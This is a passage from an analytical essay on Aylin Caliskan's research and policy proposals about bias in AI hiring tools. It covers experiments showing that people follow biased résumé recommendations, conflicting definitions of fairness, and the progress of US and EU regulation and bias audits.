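Four years later, her group tested whether people correct a biased AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues ran an online experiment with 528 people in the United States. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, and two were all Black, all Asian or all Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. These four had equally good work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was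 included as an attention check. Participants who rejected him had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, which showed which group they favoured.

All the candidates were men, and the researchers signalled race through names and membership of student or cultural associations. Half of the 16 occupations were high-status, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher. Participants made their first choice without AI. In the other three rounds they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For some participants the bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, and for others it reversed them. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,526 decisions.

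The results for high-status jobs were as follows:

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

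People reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. The widely quoted figure of 90% comes from the severe cases. The results for low-status jobs were similar, though people followed severe bias slightly less often, about 85% of the time. In a press release quoted by the trade publication HR Dive, Wilson said that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless they were obvious, but on these figures people showed little resistance even to obvious bias.

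The researchers took the moderate levels of bias from three recent embedding models that ranked résumés by how close they were to a job description. On average, the models ranked white candidates above each of the other groups, for both high-status and low-status jobs. This supports Caliskan's 2021 premise better than the Amazon case does, because the embeddings produced the ranking directly, with no fine-tuning on a company's past decisions. Embeddings may therefore matter a good deal in a search tool that ranks candidates, but much less in an application that learns its task from other data.

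### What reduced the effect?

Some participants took an Implicit Association Test on race and status before screening the résumés, and the others took it afterwards. Taking it first seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, which for high-status jobs meant choosing more Black and Hispanic candidates. Wilson and colleagues present this as a sign that bias training could help. The evidence is weak, because the order of the tasks had a significant effect overall but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The researchers also don't report that people who took the test first followed the AI less closely, so the test may have changed whom people preferred without reducing their reliance on the AI.

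In an exploratory analysis, neither previous hiring experience, familiarity with AI in hiring, nor scores on the association test helped predict people's choices. People's opinions of the recommendations did make a difference, but even those who rated them as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the recommendations were severely biased against white candidates than they had been without AI.

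In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Brookings Institution, 2025), a policy article about the experiment, Wilson and Caliskan conclude that AI seriously threatens people's ability to make decisions free from hidden influence. They may be right, but the experiment made people easy to influence. The four real candidates were equally qualified, so participants in a hurry lost nothing by using the AI's advice to break the tie. The bias was also hard to see in a single decision. Recommending two white candidates out of four might be fair and becomes suspicious only when it happens repeatedly, but participants saw each level of bias only once. The researchers had also told them that the study was about efficiency and whether AI agreed with people.

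For these reasons, the experiment is strong evidence against untrained, hurried review but much weaker evidence against what Caliskan proposed. Her experts would know that the system might be biased and would have standards to judge it by. She also wanted people to audit each stage of a system's development, and an auditor who looks at thousands of recommendations together can spot a pattern that a recruiter would not notice in a single recommendation.

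Companies can more easily afford the kind of review that failed. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, so most already use human reviewers, whatever their training. The group has continued this work in *Resume Screening, Fast and Slow*, which Caliskan lists among her 2026 publications.

Professional recruiters may do better than online volunteers, but interviews with them give reason for doubt. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI at work. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI had already shaped the evidence for their decisions by helping to write job requirements, set interview criteria and summarise what candidates had said. It is much harder for a reviewer to notice what a summary has left out than to reject a recommendation.

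Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI, because managers demanded it or applicants were using it too. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills, which would make their oversight worse over time. The study relies on what recruiters said about their own work, and only 19 of the 560 people approached on LinkedIn took part, so it can't show how often recruiters miss or correct a biased recommendation.

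Better information might make reviewers more effective. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness helped in an experiment on parole decisions. Earlier results on explanations are mixed, as Wilson and colleagues note, and often depend on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task. None of these studies tested Caliskan's full proposal, in which trained and diverse experts work to an agreed standard.

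### Which kind of fairness?

Such experts would also have to agree on what counts as fair. Caliskan warns in the 2021 essay that meeting a fairness criterion in one context can discriminate against a group in another. She adds that companies could use technical tricks to satisfy a criterion while still discriminating.

Definitions of fairness can conflict even within a single decision. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for 60 interviews, and that 50 people in the first group are qualified but only 25 in the second. If fairness means equal interview rates, each group gets 30 places. Every qualified person in the second group can then be interviewed, but at least 20 qualified people in the first group miss out. If fairness means that qualified people have the same chance whatever their group, and only qualified people are interviewed, the first group gets 40 places and the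 second gets 20, so the first group's interview rate is twice the second's. Even a well-trained reviewer cannot satisfy both definitions with these applicants without interviewing unqualified people in place of qualified ones.

In the AIhub interview, Caliskan told Rafai that researchers still need to work out which of the many notions of fairness suits which setting. Even after choosing one, an auditor has to decide where to apply it. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million real applications to 156 employers that all used screening algorithms from the same vendor. Earlier research had pooled a vendor's data and found little sign of discrimination. Pooling can hide discrimination, because an algorithm that favours a group for one job and disadvantages it for another may look balanced overall.

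Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, as US employment law requires, and found that about 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm disadvantaged Black people by the law's standards. The figure for Asian applicants was about 15%.

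## What did the essays ask of policymakers, and what has been done?

In the Brookings essay, Caliskan argues that nobody should expect technology companies, governments or other powerful organisations to regulate their own AI. Her main reason is that fairness has many definitions. She doesn't explain why that rules out self-regulation, but a company that checks itself could presumably choose whichever definition its system already meets. A regulator would also have to choose a definition, so this is an argument for giving the choice to someone who answers to the public.

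Caliskan warns that companies could fake fairness with technical tricks. She cites a 2020 paper by Chang and colleagues, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The resulting model can meet a fairness criterion on that data and still treat new cases less fairly. The paper supports the claim that a system can pass a fairness test and still discriminate, but not the claim that companies arrange this on purpose.

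Caliskan has better evidence that companies have a conflict of interest. She argues that they profit from personal data they collect without paying users, and she cites research on skewed outcomes in Facebook's ad delivery. She also cites an experiment in which Facebook studied how biased text could manipulate users' emotions. These cases come from one company and don't involve biased language models, but they do show the company putting its own aims first.

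Her last reason is that an AI aligned with human values and able to regulate itself "might take centuries" to develop. She gives no source or reasoning for this estimate. Her case for outside checks doesn't depend on it, because a conflict of interest justifies them however fast AI improves.

### The 2021 recommendations

Caliskan rarely says who should carry out her recommendations. Where she names nobody, the middle column gives whoever would most plausibly have to act.

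| What she asked for | Who would act | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of what algorithms show people, for example on social media | Auditors with access to the platforms | Who appoints the auditors, and what happens when they find bias |
| Third-party quality and fairness checks before AI is used in decisions | Companies and government agencies, which would have to pass | Which definition of fairness applies, and who approves the checkers |
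| Standards for training data | A standards body and developers | How to test the data, and what would fail |
| Standards for sharing models, embeddings and training data with researchers | Developers | Which researchers qualify, and how to protect personal data |
| Regulation of algorithms that make consequential decisions | Lawmakers and regulators | Which decisions count, and what the penalties are |
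| A federal privacy law | Congress | What rights people would have, and how the law would reduce bias |
| A more diverse AI workforce, trained in ethics | Employers and universities | Who pays, and how to measure success |

The standards for training data would cover which populations the data represents and whether it contains influence operations, machine-written text or a disproportionate amount of political advertising. Caliskan suggests borrowing methods from data security to check that the text is authentic. But she reports that many experts couldn't tell GPT-3's writing from a person's, so machine-written text would probably be hard to find.

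Caliskan argues that a diverse workforce may notice biases before a system is released, partly through lived experience. This is plausible, but she presents no measurements comparing diverse teams with others. In her conclusion, she also calls for regulation "in a decentralized fashion" but doesn't say whether she means regulation by states, by separate regulators for each industry, or something else.

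### Research access and privacy

In 2021 researchers could ask for permission to send prompts to GPT-3, but they couldn't see its embeddings or training data. Caliskan put the computing cost of training the model at about $12 million, far more than most researchers could spend on a replica. She concluded that without access to the embeddings and data, studying the harms of such models "is not possible". That claim was too strong, since her own example of the doctor and the nurse came from prompts, as did the later findings of Bai and colleagues. Prompts can reveal a bias, but they are much less useful for tracing it to its source.

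Caliskan acknowledges that privacy is an obstacle to sharing training text. She writes that privacy laws prevent developers from releasing it, and that researchers had extracted personal information from a finished language model. Yet she proposes starting with another privacy law, which could make sharing harder. She also overlooks companies' commercial reasons for keeping their data secret.

The two aims are compatible if researchers can run tests on the data in a secure setting without taking copies. Caliskan calls for an "environment" in which researchers, developers and policymakers could work on the models together, but she doesn't describe how it would protect anyone's data.

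Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, have since met part of her demand. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a study that used three of them to compare 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions. The researchers could compute the embeddings themselves, which a closed model might not have allowed.

The training data was less accessible. The researchers wanted the names on their résumés to reflect how often names occur in training text. Mistral, the company whose model underlies all three, has not published its training data, so the researchers instead counted names in DOLMA, an open collection of training text.

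Wilson and Caliskan suggest that testing open models can approximate testing the proprietary systems employers buy. The approximation could be poor, since Steed and colleagues found that an application's training data can matter more than the general model it is built on.

European law requires a little more openness about data. According to Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to summarize their training content. It exempts many open-source models from most of its transparency requirements, but not from this one. Researchers can learn from a summary which sources a developer used, but they can't use it to trace a stereotype to particular sentences in the training data.

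### How her advice developed

The IJCAI essay doesn't list policy recommendations, but in it Caliskan calls her research agenda "crucial for informing evidence-based technology policy" and writes that policy documents around the world have cited her 2021 and 2022 Brookings essays. She doesn't name the documents, and a citation doesn't show that a government took her advice. Her more specific proposals are in four later Brookings essays, each written with a co-author.

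The first was *Managing the risks of inevitably biased visual artificial intelligence systems*, which Caliskan wrote with Ryan Steed in 2022. They had asked the image model iGPT to complete pictures from a face alone. It gave women bikinis or low-cut tops 52% of the time, and men revealing clothing 7% of the time. They supported bans on unacceptable uses of AI, extra checks on high-risk products, impact assessments and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They also wanted a standard process for issuing safety updates and recalls, which the 2021 essay did not mention.

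Caliskan and Steed noted that no standard system recorded when, where and how organisations used AI, so a model's harmful effects could outlast the model itself. Recalling a faulty model would require knowing where it is used.

Caliskan returned to this gap in January 2024 with Kristian Lum, in *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*. An auditor of a lending model knows that it predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, but a chatbot has no such fixed purpose. In hiring alone, an employer might use one to score applicants or summarise interview notes, an applicant to write a cover letter, and a former manager to write a reference. Each use can introduce bias in a different way, so Caliskan and Lum argued that researchers can't design good tests until they know how people use the models.

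Caliskan and Lum proposed extending the reporting duties that US federal agencies already had. The government had recently catalogued more than 700 uses of AI by its agencies, and a 2023 Senate bill would have required financial companies to report theirs. To cover other users, Caliskan and Lum wanted AI companies to analyse their usage logs and publish the results while protecting users' privacy. They expected resistance because the information gives companies a competitive advantage. Caliskan's home page lists a 2026 paper on reporting about the use of generative AI.

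Caliskan wrote two essays about hiring with Kyra Wilson in 2025. In April, they called for regular audits with public results, and for employers to disclose their use of AI to applicants and obtain their consent. They also wanted applicants to be able to contest decisions, as US law has let people contest errors in background checks and credit reports for over 50 years.

They wanted audits to also check combinations of race and gender. In their tests, the models always favoured white men's names over Black men's. Black men's disadvantage would look smaller if an auditor checked race and gender separately.

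Their most significant change was on human review. In 2021 Caliskan presented expert reviewers as an alternative to debiasing. Now she and Wilson warned lawmakers not to exempt a system from auditing just because a person works alongside it. By November they had the results of their experiment on biased recommendations, and in their Brookings Institution article they concluded that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough.

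That article also asks governments to cover disparate impact, discrimination that results from a practice whether or not anyone intended it. Texas passed a law in 2025 that holds developers and users of AI liable only if they meant to discriminate. Such a law would rarely apply to the biases Caliskan studies, which nobody intends.

### What governments have done

Congress has not passed the privacy law that Caliskan called a starting point. According to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), Congress has considered three major proposals since 2022, and each ran into disputes over whether to override state laws. The first, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, linked privacy to bias, which the 2021 essay did not do. As the ACLU of Florida points out, the bill would have prohibited using data in ways that discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics,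 including in AI tools.

The latest proposal, the SECURE Data Act, had a hearing in June 2026, but Quinlan quotes a privacy expert who called the chance of any such law passing that year "vanishingly small". States have passed their own privacy laws, and more are due to take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) lists federal privacy legislation among the party's possible priorities.

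Federal policy on bias has moved away from what Caliskan wanted. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal agency enforcing the laws against job discrimination, told employers that using AI did not reduce their responsibilities. That guidance disappeared when President Trump took office in January 2025, according to Wilson and Caliskan. The commission later halted its investigations into disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that a biased model is most likely to cause, although the laws haven't changed.

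The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published guidance on AI bias, which Caliskan and Steed welcomed in 2022. NIST presents it as a first step towards more detailed advice, and companies don't have to follow it.

New York City has come closest to requiring the audits she proposed. Its law on AI hiring tools, which has applied since 2023, requires bias audits. But firms that use AI alongside human decision-makers can be exempt from disclosure, and Wilson and Caliskan object that each firm decides for itself whether it qualifies. This also makes compliance hard to measure, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law, considers itself exempt or doesn't use such a tool. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the law's weaknesses have limited its effect on discrimination, but they give no compliance figures.

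Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by creating a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that drops this duty. The new law focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Colorado has therefore kept human review, which performed badly in Caliskan's experiment.

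Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that these rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law and so leave out many automated systems.

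State AI laws may not last. In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House proposed a framework that would override them for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

The EU's AI Act is closer to Caliskan's recommendations as a whole. It classes recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. According to OnLabor's *Europe Is Regulating AI Hiring*, developers who learn that a system may be unfair must investigate and correct it, recalling the model if necessary, and employers must keep logs that regulators can use to test for discrimination. However, Article 43 lets developers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance before sale, whereas Caliskan wanted a third party to do it.

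These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to AI used in recruitment, and the later one to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Should bias audits be mandatory?

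A mandatory audit can give false assurance because it tests a system on particular cases at a particular time, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system to pass. Caliskan's warning about faked compliance therefore applies to a government's test as much as to a company's. An employer might cite a clean audit while the system discriminates in a job the auditor never examined, or in one whose results were hidden in an average, as Bommasani and colleagues found can happen.

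Businesses also object to the cost. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on AI discrimination in 2025, citing the burden on smaller firms and the threat to innovation. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complained that Colorado had published no estimate of compliance costs (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked Colorado for stronger rules.

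To guard against false assurance, Wilson and Caliskan recommend regular, independent audits with clear guidelines and access to proprietary systems. They cite a UK audit of AI recruitment software that found several weaknesses in fairness and privacy and led the data protection regulator to make nearly 300 recommendations. This shows that an auditor with enough access can find problems, though Wilson and Caliskan don't report how much discrimination fell afterwards.

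In response to critics' concerns about cost, the Brookings Institution article argues that regulation can encourage useful innovation and that tax incentives could offset the cost of developing AI responsibly. Like the critics, it gives no cost estimates, so neither side has shown whether a small firm could afford an audit.

The case for mandatory audits is strongest for hiring tools, because an auditor knows what decision the tool makes and can count who gets through for each job. The case is much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because an auditor would first need the information about everyday use that Caliskan and Lum asked companies to publish, and would still have to decide which uses to test.
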